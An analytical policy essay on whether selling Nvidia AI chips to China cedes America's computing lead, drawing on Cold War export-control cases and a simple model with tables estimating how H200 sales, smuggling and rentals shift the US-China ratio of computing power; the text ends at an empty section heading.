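The plant also had a large American computer. The supplier had agreed to monitor its use and regularly sent the Commerce Department reports on who had used it. The reports were enormous printouts, and OTA had good reason to believe that officials only spot-checked them, if they analyzed them at all. The conditions on H200 sales require buyers to screen remote users, and they could fail in the same way if U.S. officials don't check the results.

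### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet submarines

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, and a badly shaped propeller is noisy. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation, sold the Soviet Union eight milling machines for cutting propellers. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the four largest cost $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across while moving along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers and software to control them.

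The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the Western committee on strategic exports, which banned machine tools with three or more independent axes. Both companies got approval from their governments by describing the goods as less capable than they were. Toshiba Corporation later hired a New York law firm to investigate, and the firm reported disguised machines, stifled whistle-blowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*. A stricter licensing policy would not have prevented the sale, because it was already illegal and the companies had misled the officials who approved it.

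American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to find, and some accounts claimed the submarines had become 20 times quieter. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range wide enough to show that nobody had a good way to measure the harm.

The first two steps are well established. The machines went to a submarine factory in Leningrad, specialists installed the computers there, and Kongsberg signed a five-year service agreement, so the buyer got expert help as well as hardware. More precise propellers were plausibly quieter. The dispute is over how much of the improvement would have come without these sales.

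Toshiba, which was trying to avoid a ban on its American sales, argued that the Soviets already had such machines. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports that the company's employees said they had seen French propeller-milling machines while installing Toshiba's in 1983. An American official replied that "the submarines started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in", which would mean that the French machines had not been good enough. Norwegian police soon reported that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The police finding deserves more weight than Toshiba's claim because it made a Norwegian state company look worse, but it does not show that any of the 140 could do what the nine-axis machines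 did.

The official's account oversimplifies the timing. The Victor III, a Soviet attack submarine already much quieter than its predecessors, entered service in the late 1970s, but the first two Toshiba machines were not in place until the end of 1983.

The Walker spy ring is another possible explanation. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, and his recruits let the Soviet Union decipher US Navy messages from 1967 to 1984, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. Soviet officers could have learned from those messages how easily the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by sound. Ira Dyer, an acoustics expert at MIT, said in 1987 that Moscow had long seemed indifferent to how loud its submarines were, according to The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* (2020).

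Some naval people supposedly called the Victor III boats "Walker submarines", according to The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III*. The nickname shows what Western sailors believed, so it is weak evidence of why Soviet designers changed their approach. But the Walker explanation fits the dates better than the Toshiba one.

The historian Owen Cote counted both the spy ring and the nine-axis machine as major blows to American anti-submarine work, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Innovation in the U.S. Navy's Silent Cold War Struggle with Soviet Submarine*. The two explanations are compatible, because the spies could have told Moscow that noise mattered and the machines could then have helped reduce propeller noise. Designers also had to quiet the pumps, the engines and the mountings that pass vibration to the hull, and no propeller machine would help with those. The Toshiba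 sale probably gave the Soviet navy better propellers sooner than it would otherwise have had them, but it cannot explain the whole improvement.

### How much the Soviet military gained overall

Gustafson argued that debates over exports paid too much attention to the product and too little to the buyer. He thought the important question in the long run was whether Soviet industry could absorb a technology, spread it beyond one or two showcase factories and develop it further. Doing so depended on expertise, which hardware alone did not provide. An industrial research director quoted by OTA compared technology transfer to an organ transplant, which fails if the body rejects the organ.

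Most civilian industries in the Soviet Union rejected purchased technology. Factory managers often had no incentive to introduce new methods, and imported equipment could be out of date by the time it was running. Gustafson concluded that these obstacles did far more to limit Soviet gains than any Western embargo could. But he saw a clear case for export controls in high-priority sectors, above all the military, where Soviet engineers were skilled and learned quickly from foreign technology.

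The Defense Department was more alarmed. In the early 1980s, more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western equipment and documents, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Documents on the American F-18 fighter, for example, saved Soviet radar designers about five years. The department also argued that equipment had lasting value even without know-how, because Soviet engineers took it apart and copied it. They copied one Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept the American part number.

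The figure of 5,000 projects is less dramatic than it sounds, because it includes projects that gained only a little. Western technology changed the technical approach of about a hundred weapons projects a year and raised the technical level of several thousand others. The department also acknowledged that the Soviets still took about as long to field an advanced weapon, and that the gain was mostly in what the weapon could do.

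The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Defense Department was describing the sector that Gustafson had already identified as good at learning. They do disagree about hardware, and the copied grinders and microprocessors are evidence for the department's view.

Export licences could have prevented only some of these gains. By the department's count, Soviet and East European intelligence services obtained about 90 percent of the most significant items. OTA's 1983 update of *Technology and East-West Trade* notes that Admiral Bobby Inman, a senior intelligence official, attributed some 70 percent of the military gains to those services.

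OTA agreed that the Soviet military had benefited, but found it "extremely rare" for the Soviets to obtain a military technology that they could not have produced themselves, later and at greater expense. In most cases, then, refusing to sell could at most have delayed them. A delay can matter a lot if a war breaks out in the meantime, as with the MiG-15 in Korea.

OTA also warned against judging old licences with hindsight. Officials may have knowingly accepted the military risk for economic or political reasons, or they may have had no way to foresee the military use. The buyer might also have got the same technology elsewhere.

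### Whether AI chips reach the Chinese military

In the summer of 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN that "we don't have to worry about" China's military using American chips. Sobolik and other national security specialists, including former Trump administration officials, wrote to Howard Lutnick that Huang was wrong. Days later, according to The Dispatch, news broke that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had made several procurement requests for the H20 and other Nvidia hardware over the previous year.

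The requests are good evidence that parts of the PLA wanted the chips, and they make Huang's assurance hard to defend, but they do not show that anyone delivered any chips.

Chips may not have to reach a military base to be used for military work. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, China's government encourages civilian companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. A company can therefore buy chips for its own data center and do military work on them. In 1979 the US Office of Technology Assessment considered large computers in Soviet oilfields a low risk, partly because the Soviets could not easily move and reprogram them without detection. A modern data center can run military jobs alongside commercial ones without moving any hardware.

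Military-civil fusion is Beijing's goal, and it does not mean that every Chinese company works for the PLA. Companies with foreign customers have a reason to refuse such work, since Washington can put them on the Entity List for it. But an American exporter can't easily tell which companies have refused, and those companies may change their minds in a crisis.

### What the PLA can do with them

Chinese AI developers can clearly absorb the chips. They have used Nvidia hardware for years and train models that trail the best American ones by months, so they resemble the skilled Soviet sectors for which Gustafson favored controls. It is less clear how well the PLA can absorb the AI they build, because a military also needs suitable data, secure networks and officers who know when to distrust a model's answer.

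Sobolik described several products that Chinese companies have built on language models for military and political use, but cited no tests of how well they work. The Tianji Military Model Platform supports missile defense and strikes on briefly exposed targets. XSimVerse, which uses DeepSeek's open-weight model, helps train drones and detect low-flying threats. Researchers at Vanderbilt University warned in August 2025 that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using AI-written messages to influence politics abroad, particularly by targeting members of Congress.

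Some of his other evidence relates less directly to chips. He cited a count of new AI data centers in China by Strider, an intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. They counted eight in 2021, 18 more by the end of 2022 and 44 more in 2024. He presented this as the PLA's investment in AI, but only some of the models that run in these centers have military clients. He also mentioned a robot dog with a rifle on its back that appeared in a Chinese exercise with Cambodia in 2024. Such a robot can run on a small processor or a soldier's remote control, so it is little evidence of a need for an H20.

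XSimVerse suggests how American chips can help the PLA even if the PLA doesn't own any. DeepSeek used legally exported H800s for its language model and published the weights, and another company built XSimVerse, a military product, on them. The fourth step is still doubtful here, because that company could have used a different open-weight model, perhaps an American one. The military gain from the H800s is therefore only the difference between DeepSeek's model and the next best freely available one.

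### How much computing military uses require

Huang also claimed that the Chinese military does not need Nvidia's chips. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but there are reasons to take the claim seriously. A careful army would hesitate to depend on hardware from its main rival. Beijing voiced security concerns about the H20 in 2025, though Sobolik suspected that it did so to get better chips. China also fielded missiles, ships and aircraft long before it had modern AI chips.

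Whether the PLA needs imported chips for AI depends on what it wants to do. Suppose 10,000 staff officers each have a language model write 100,000 words a day, a billion in all. A chip that produces 1,000 words a second while serving many users can write about 86 million words a day, so 12 chips would be enough. Allowing ten times as many for busy hours brings the total to 120. The US government approved more than 7,000 times that number for export to China between December 2025 and May 2026.

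Other uses need far more chips. If 100,000 AI agents searched foreign computer networks for weaknesses day and night, each producing 50 words a second, they would produce five million words a second and occupy 5,000 chips. Training a leading model takes even more. OTA made a similar point about computers in 1979, when it wrote that selling 5,000 differs in kind from selling five.

Refusing further sales would do little to stop the smaller uses. China already has hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and it could give the PLA first claim on them, as Moscow gave its army first claim on trucks. Huang is largely right on this point. The PLA could run a planning assistant, and probably even the 5,000-chip operation, on hardware already in the country.

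But the comparison with trucks does not apply to the models themselves. A shortage of trucks for Soviet civilians did not make the army's trucks any worse. If China's civilian laboratories get fewer chips, however, their models will probably be weaker, and so will whatever the PLA builds on them. The strongest military argument against selling the chips therefore concerns the laboratories that train China's best models, even if none of them ever signs a contract with the PLA. This argument holds only if the sale adds enough computing power, beyond what those laboratories would have had anyway, to make their models noticeably better.

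## How much computing power American sales add in China

A sale cedes only what the buyer would otherwise have lacked. If a Chinese laboratory buys H200s instead of Huawei chips that would have provided the same computing power, Nvidia earns money but the sale adds nothing to China's total. Any claim about how much a sale gives away therefore depends on an estimate of the counterfactual supply, which is what the buyer would have obtained or built if the seller had refused.

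Let A be the computing power on the seller's side and C the rival's. The seller ships S units of computing power. A share d of them replaces supply that the rival would have had anyway, so only (1 − d)S is new to the rival. A share e comes from what the seller's own users would have received, since factories can make only so many chips. The ratio between the two sides then moves from A/C to

(A − eS) / (C + (1 − d)S)

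Suppose the seller's side has 100 units of computing power (A), the rival has 10 (C), and the seller sells the rival 10 (S). Suppose also that 30% of the units sold replace other supply (d = 0.3) and half would otherwise have gone to the seller's own users (e = 0.5). The seller's side gives up 5 units and keeps 95, while the rival gains 7 and has 17. The ratio between them falls from 10 to about 5.6. It would have stayed at 10 if every unit sold had replaced other supply (d = 1) and none had come from the seller's own users (e = 0).

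Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Ratio after the sale |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.6 |
| Nothing replaces other supply (d = 0) | 4.8 |
| Everything replaces other supply (d = 1) | 9.5 |
| Nothing comes from the seller's users (e = 0) | 5.9 |
| Everything comes from the seller's users (e = 1) | 5.3 |
| Half as many units (S = 5) | 7.2 |
| Twice as many units (S = 20) | 3.8 |

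The share of a sale that would otherwise have gone to the seller's own users hardly matters. A side with 100 units loses little by giving up 5 or 10, but those units are a large addition for a rival that has only 10. The size of the sale and the share that replaces supply the rival would have obtained elsewhere therefore deserve most of the attention.

### A common unit for different chips

A million Blackwell chips provide far more computing power than a million H20s, so researchers convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic. An H200 counts as about one because it has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory.

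The table uses total processing performance, the measure in the American export rules. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the scores for the H200 and Huawei's 910C, citing the Institute for Progress. The other scores are calculated from the chips' published speeds.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Compared with an H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 0.15 |
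| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 0.76 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 3.4 |

TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put the H200 at 13 times the speed of the H20, twice the ratio these scores imply. But only its H200 figure assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications.

Such scores leave out memory, so they understate the H20's value for inference. A critic who worries about inference should therefore count more computing power in a shipment of H20s than a critic who worries about training. The scores also understate the value of some Huawei chips for inference. Epoch AI calculates that the 950DT, the Ascend 950 version with faster memory, may match the B300 in memory speed per dollar if Huawei charges about $20,000 and Nvidia about $40,000.

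### What China makes for itself

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 figure is about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But most of Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their total computing power equals that of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's chips.

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Ascend production. Before American controls on this memory took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign units, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, suitable for processing a user's prompt but not for generating the answer. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would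 still make only about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028.

Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that come out working, is the other limit. A larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect, especially on a less mature production line. Each Huawei 910C had two pieces of about 665 square millimeters, and many of these pieces reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 depends more on SMIC, and Huawei shrank the pieces to about 400 square millimeters, probably to get more working chips. This would explain why the 950 scores a third lower than the 910C.

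Forecasts made in 2025 now look uneven in accuracy. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced production to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026. If all of that capacity went to Ascends, Huawei could have had tens of millions of processor pieces a year. But SMIC's capacity is a poor guide to actual output, because a processor without memory is not a usable AI chip. SemiAnalysis also predicted the memory shortage, as The Decoder reported. Its projection of 805,000 Ascends for 2025 almost exactly matches Epoch AI's later estimate, though the two figures are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes some of its data from SemiAnalysis. The Trump administration's figure of 200,000 now looks far too low.

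IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies (the processor pieces inside chips) for the whole Ascend line. Epoch AI now expects only 430,000 of the 910C. But it puts the total at 1.5 million chips, nearly all with two dies each, which would require about 3 million dies. Huawei seems to have made more chips than the report predicted, but less powerful ones.

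Other Chinese companies add to the total. Cambricon, a chip designer, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but it needs the same SMIC production lines and scarce memory as Huawei. Adding its target to Huawei's output would count some of that capacity and memory twice.

### What American companies sold and Beijing let in

Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That was nearly 1.5 million chips, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Washington lifted the ban in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume. The deal that Sobolik attacked in August 2025 therefore seems to have added very little computing power in China.

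Something similar happened with the H200, on a larger scale. The Institute for Progress estimated in 2025 that China would buy more than 2 million chips over the following year if nothing limited exports (cited in Phillips-Robins, Carnegie Endowment, 2025). TechInsights put unconstrained demand at $40 billion to $50 billion. The January 2026 rule capped sales to China at half of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that cap at about 890,000 chips.

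These forecasts were about right on demand and on how many chips the US would approve, but deliveries fell far short. Exporters applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and by May BIS had approved more than 879,000, almost exactly the number IAPS expected the rule to allow.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips. AsiaOne also reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by early November, which suggests a similar scale.

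Nvidia's sales are hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, about a third of the price of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500. Either Nvidia sold most of them in earlier quarters, or it has not yet recorded the sales, or the anonymous sources overstated the number.

Beijing's limits also affect how much each delivered chip adds. In the summer, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. Admitting foreign chips only where China's own industry falls short keeps both S and d small. Few H200s got in, and those that did probably added nearly their full computing power.

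On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Kress did not explain why or rule out resuming. The chips already in Hong Kong, which would equal about two thirds of Huawei's output for 2026, could still reach Chinese laboratories. The US government has licensed them, so the decision is now mostly up to the Chinese government.

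Orders for the RTX Pro 5500 are even less reliable for estimating deliveries. Customers in China have ordered more than 6 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said in October that Nvidia might fill 5 to 10 percent of the orders, or 300,000 to 600,000 cards. By November the estimate had fallen to 1 percent, or around 60,000 cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Companies that expect a shortage also tend to order more than they need, so these customers would probably have bought fewer than 6 million even if Nvidia could have filled every order.

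### Smuggled and rented computing power

China's own supply, C, includes chips that American law was supposed to keep out. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 combines two estimates. The first starts with chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, then adds an allowance for undetected cases, giving 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, giving 700,000. The estimates' ranges overlap widely, which is somewhat reassuring, although they share a few cases.

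The documented allegations of smuggling alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The full total depends on what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. The two estimates are only partly independent, because Epoch AI built part of its model on the CNAS one. Trade records offer a separate check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

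The median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what all the legal H20 imports had provided. Smuggling was therefore a major source of China's best hardware, and about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 may have been Blackwells, which no Chinese company could buy legally.

Rented computing power is harder to estimate. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 through 2025, about 9 million were available for rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The share rented by Chinese companies is unknown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total supply, including rentals, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.9 million without rentals. The difference of 900,000 gives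 a rough idea of how much Chinese companies might rent, but uncertainty about the other sources could account for all of it.

The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the remote-access rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At $40,000 per B300, $44 billion would buy 1.1 million chips, or about 3.7 million H100-equivalents. This conversion is crude because part of the money pays for networking equipment and the affected data centers also have non-Chinese customers. But even a quarter of that computing power would exceed Huawei's output for 2026. Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-controls lawyer, thinks this may have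 happened in data centers outside China.

If so, the new rule matters more for China's computing power than the H200 sales have so far. It also means that any chips licensed for sale later would add more, because a company that can no longer rent computing power has fewer alternatives. Better enforcement against smuggling would have the same effect.

### Whose chips they would have been

TechInsights wrote in December 2025 that additional Chinese demand competes directly with Nvidia's existing customers while supply is short. Kress indirectly supported this in November when she said the new restrictions would not hurt Nvidia's overall revenue because customers were already waiting for newer chips such as Vera Rubin. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, each one sold to China leaves one fewer for other customers.

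That somebody need not be American, since Nvidia also has customers in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia. The H200 and Vera Rubin use different TSMC production lines, so making one fewer H200 does not free the capacity to make a Rubin, though both need high-bandwidth memory. For new production, a reasonable guess is that e is around one half. For chips Nvidia has already made to fill Chinese orders, e depends on whether Nvidia can find other buyers.

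### Why published estimates differ

The Institute for Progress produced the best-known scenario study in 2025, when the administration was considering sales of the B30A, a version of Blackwell for China. The study estimated how much computing power each country would obtain in 2026. With no American exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much as China. If Washington approved the B30A, that ratio would fall to less than four. In the most aggressive scenario, in which other American companies also sold comparable chips, China would obtain 1.1 times as much as the United States.

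The study assumed that Chinese companies would want the B30A in very large numbers. A B30A training cluster would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful B300 cluster, and Chinese subsidies could easily cover the difference.

If A = 31 and C = 1 in the formula, and every exported chip adds to China's supply (d = 0) and comes from American users (e = 1), sales of about 5.4 units, or 17 percent of the American supply, would bring the ratio down to four. For China to have 1.1 times as much computing power as the United States, sales would have to reach almost 16 units, about half of the American supply. Nvidia might have accepted sales on that scale, but the US government would probably have stopped them well before then, which makes the fourfold ratio much more plausible than a Chinese lead.

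The starting ratio of 31 is fairly close to Epoch AI's current estimate that Nvidia will make about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. That estimate compares two companies rather than two countries, and the scenario left out the chips smuggled into China. Trump did not approve the B30A, so nobody has been able to test the other results.

Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argued that H200 sales would add to China's total computing power rather than replace Chinese chips, because even Huawei's peak production would fall well short of demand. On this argument, d in the formula is close to zero.

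The White House was less concerned. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved the H200 partly because they believed Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system already performed about as well as the H200 and Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. If China can build equivalent machines anyway, d is close to one and a sale adds little to China's computing power.

The two sides disagree mainly about d, and the White House's argument confuses quality with quantity. CloudMatrix uses 384 Huawei chips to compete with a system of 72 Nvidia chips, more than five times as many, and China is short of the memory needed to make them. Refusing to sell H200s would not have increased the supply of memory in 2026. Prices also suggest that Chinese buyers had no good substitute. According to AsiaOne, sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s in late October,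 about three times the price a year earlier.

A Huawei chip is also not a full replacement for an Nvidia chip of the same speed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software may improve as more Chinese laboratories use it.

But d is still above zero, because a legal chip can replace a smuggled one. If the 879,000 licensed chips had all arrived and ended smuggling on the scale of 2025, 480,000 of them would have replaced chips that China was getting anyway, and d would have been about 0.55. That is an upper limit, since not all buyers of smuggled Blackwells would settle for H200s. Over several years, d could also rise if American refusals to sell lead China to build up its chip industry faster.

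Phillips-Robins's more moderate view depends on S. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that what mattered was whether the United States sold China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

### The ratio with 2026 figures

Suppose that at the start of 2026 the United States had 14 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million, a ratio of seven to one. These figures fit Epoch AI's estimates. The table treats every licensed chip as an H200, sets e at 0.5, and compares a low value of d with a high one.

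| Chips that reach China | Ratio if d = 0.2 | Ratio if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 (rough estimate of recent deliveries) | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| 680,000 (the same plus the Hong Kong stock) | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 879,000 (all that BIS approved by May) | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.4 million (all that exporters applied for) | 2.6 | 4.6 |

Deliveries have been so low that the disagreement over d hardly matters. If Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong, China's computing power could rise by more than a quarter. If Washington had approved every application, the American advantage would have shrunk considerably, even under the assumption most favorable to selling.

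Delay reduces these effects because the world's stock of computing power is growing quickly. Nvidia's output in 2026 will exceed all the computing power that existed at the end of 2025. If both countries' stocks tripled before the 879,000 chips arrived, the ratio would fall from seven to about 6.2 with the low value of d, instead of to 5.0. By leaving the H200s in a warehouse, Beijing is giving up much of the effect they could have had on the ratio.

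## Whether sales keep a rival dependent

Beijing is leaving H200s in a warehouse because it doesn't want Chinese companies to depend on American chips. Some Americans want to sell the chips to create that dependence. They argue that a rival that can buy good chips will be slower to make its own, so selling protects the American lead better than refusing. If they are right, Sobolik's third premise, that a sale gives part of the lead away, is false in the long run.

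### The case for selling

Howard Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has focused more on Huawei, which he thinks would grow in a protected home market and then compete abroad. Jensen Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

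Much of the argument rests on CUDA, the software that Nvidia introduced in 2006 to let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. CUDA includes libraries of finely tuned routines for tasks such as multiplying large tables of numbers or passing data between thousands of chips. It runs only on Nvidia's hardware. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has far fewer users.

Some developers are more tied to Nvidia than others. Most AI researchers write their programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which also works with other companies' chips, so a small lab with ordinary code can switch fairly easily. A leading lab writes custom routines for its hardware and spends months tracking down faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together. It would have to redo much of that work if it switched to Huawei's Ascend chips.

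Each Nvidia chip sold in China could therefore deprive Huawei of revenue and of a customer whose engineers would have found faults in its software. According to this argument, after some years of such sales the United States could stop selling in a crisis, and China would have no comparable alternative.

### What the argument needs

For sales to keep a rival dependent, the buyer must be unable or unwilling to build a substitute, switching must be costly, and the threat to cut off supply must be credible. The sales must also slow the rival's industry enough to make up for the computing power they provide.

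Suppose a rival makes one unit of computing power this year and would double its output every year without imports. The seller offers two units a year. The table shows the rival's new supply, including imports, if imports slow the growth of its own output to 70 percent a year or to 95 percent.

| Year | No imports | Imports, own output grows 70% | Imports, own output grows 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
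| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 16.2 | 30.2 |
| Total | 63 | 45 | 69 |

If imports slow the rival's growth to 70 percent, selling works, because the rival ends up with less computing power over the six years. If the seller cut it off in year 5, it would have about 14 units instead of 32. If imports slow its growth only to 95 percent, the rival gains from the sales overall and loses little when they stop. In both cases, the sales give the rival more computing power for the first three years than it would have without them. The dependence argument therefore carries little weight for anyone who expects the decisive period in AI to come before 2029, even if it is correct.

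*Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, rejects what it calls the "addiction thesis." It says that American chips would serve as a bridge until China can make its own, and that China would not end up weaker for having used them. This claim is true in the last column of the table but false in the one before it, and American Compass did not estimate which column is closer to the facts.

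### The Soviet copies of IBM computers

The usual example of a rival that kept itself behind is the Soviet computer industry. In the late 1960s Moscow decided to build a single family of computers on the architecture of IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, so that they could run the large stock of software written for IBM machines. Sergei Lebedev, the country's most prominent computer designer, opposed the plan. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra later called the decision the greatest American victory of the Cold War.

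Copying guaranteed a lag, because Soviet engineers could start only after IBM had finished. But they may not have done better with their own designs. Soviet factories struggled to make integrated circuits and disk drives, which would have held back any computer. Earlier Soviet machines were also mostly incompatible with one another and short of software.

The case is also poor evidence for selling. CoCom's rules kept most large IBM computers out of the Soviet Union, so IBM's software attracted the Soviets without many sales. And because Soviet factories made the copies themselves, Washington gained little power to cut off the supply. If CUDA has the same attraction, Chinese engineers may keep imitating Nvidia whether or not Nvidia can sell to them.

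### A dependence that did work

Rare earths are a better example of the strategy Lutnick wanted to use on China, and the example comes from his opponents. American Compass describes a four-step Chinese method, "Acquire → Indigenize → Dominate → Weaponize", and lists rare earths among the industries where it succeeded. These metals go into magnets, motors and missiles. Foreign mines and refineries closed because they could not match Chinese prices. China now does about 90 percent of the world's processing and has repeatedly used that position to pressure other governments.

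It worked because Western governments left the buying to companies, which bought whatever was cheapest. After China held back shipments during a dispute in 2010, Japan's government paid to develop other sources, and China's share of Japanese rare-earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade. So even a rich country that is worried about its dependence may take many years to end it. But Japan tried to reduce its dependence only after the cut-off, while China began trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips well before the controls of 2022.

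### Telecommunications, railways and solar power

American Compass expects Chinese chipmakers to learn from foreign companies and then displace them, as Chinese companies did in several other industries. In 2000 the Clinton administration promised that China's entry into the World Trade Organization would let Americans "participate in building China's information infrastructure". Huawei is now the world's leading supplier of 5G networks. By 2021 China also had more than 80 percent of the world market for solar panels, a technology that Americans had largely pioneered.

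High-speed rail is the clearest example of sellers teaching their customer. In 2004 the Japanese company Kawasaki and its partners agreed to supply China with 60 trains. They delivered three complete and six as kits, and a Chinese factory built the other 51 with Japanese help. Within about a decade, Chinese manufacturers were competing with Kawasaki for orders abroad.

These cases show that Beijing doesn't accept dependence when it can avoid it. They are weaker evidence about the effect of selling chips, because the foreign companies supplied know-how or machinery as well as products, while Nvidia sells only finished chips. Kawasaki transferred designs and trained engineers, and Chinese solar companies bought production equipment from Europe and the United States. Chipmaking equipment is a closer parallel, and the warning is sound there. American Compass cites a House committee's finding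 that 70 percent of ASML's 2024 sales of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, its second-best type, went to China.

### The supercomputers of 2015 and 2016

People who think that refusing sales backfires often point to Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer. The National University of Defense Technology built it with Intel processors, and it became the world's fastest in June 2013. Intel hoped to supply the parts for an upgrade, but the US government refused a licence. In February 2015 it put the university and three supercomputing centers on the Entity List because it believed they used such machines for work on nuclear explosives. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking with processors designed in China. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the ranking's test.

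The refusal can hardly have caused that success. Sixteen months is too short to design a new processor and build a machine with 41,000 of them, and the program behind TaihuLight had already produced a smaller supercomputer with Chinese processors in 2011. TaihuLight was also less impressive than its rank suggests. It scored lower than the older machine with Intel chips on a second benchmark, which depends more on how quickly a computer can fetch data from memory.

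Tianhe-2 is a better test, since it was the machine Washington tried to stop. The university designed its own accelerator to replace Intel's, and the upgraded computer entered the ranking in 2018, nearly twice as fast as before. The refusal therefore delayed the upgrade by about three years, but it also led China to develop a part it would otherwise have imported. Whether that was a good trade depends on what China could have done with the faster machine in those years.

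Imported chips are also easy to replace in supercomputers. A government can run a few supercomputers on processors that nobody else uses and pay specialists to write the programs. An AI industry, however, needs millions of chips, as well as software that thousands of ordinary engineers can use.

### Beijing's policy on American chips

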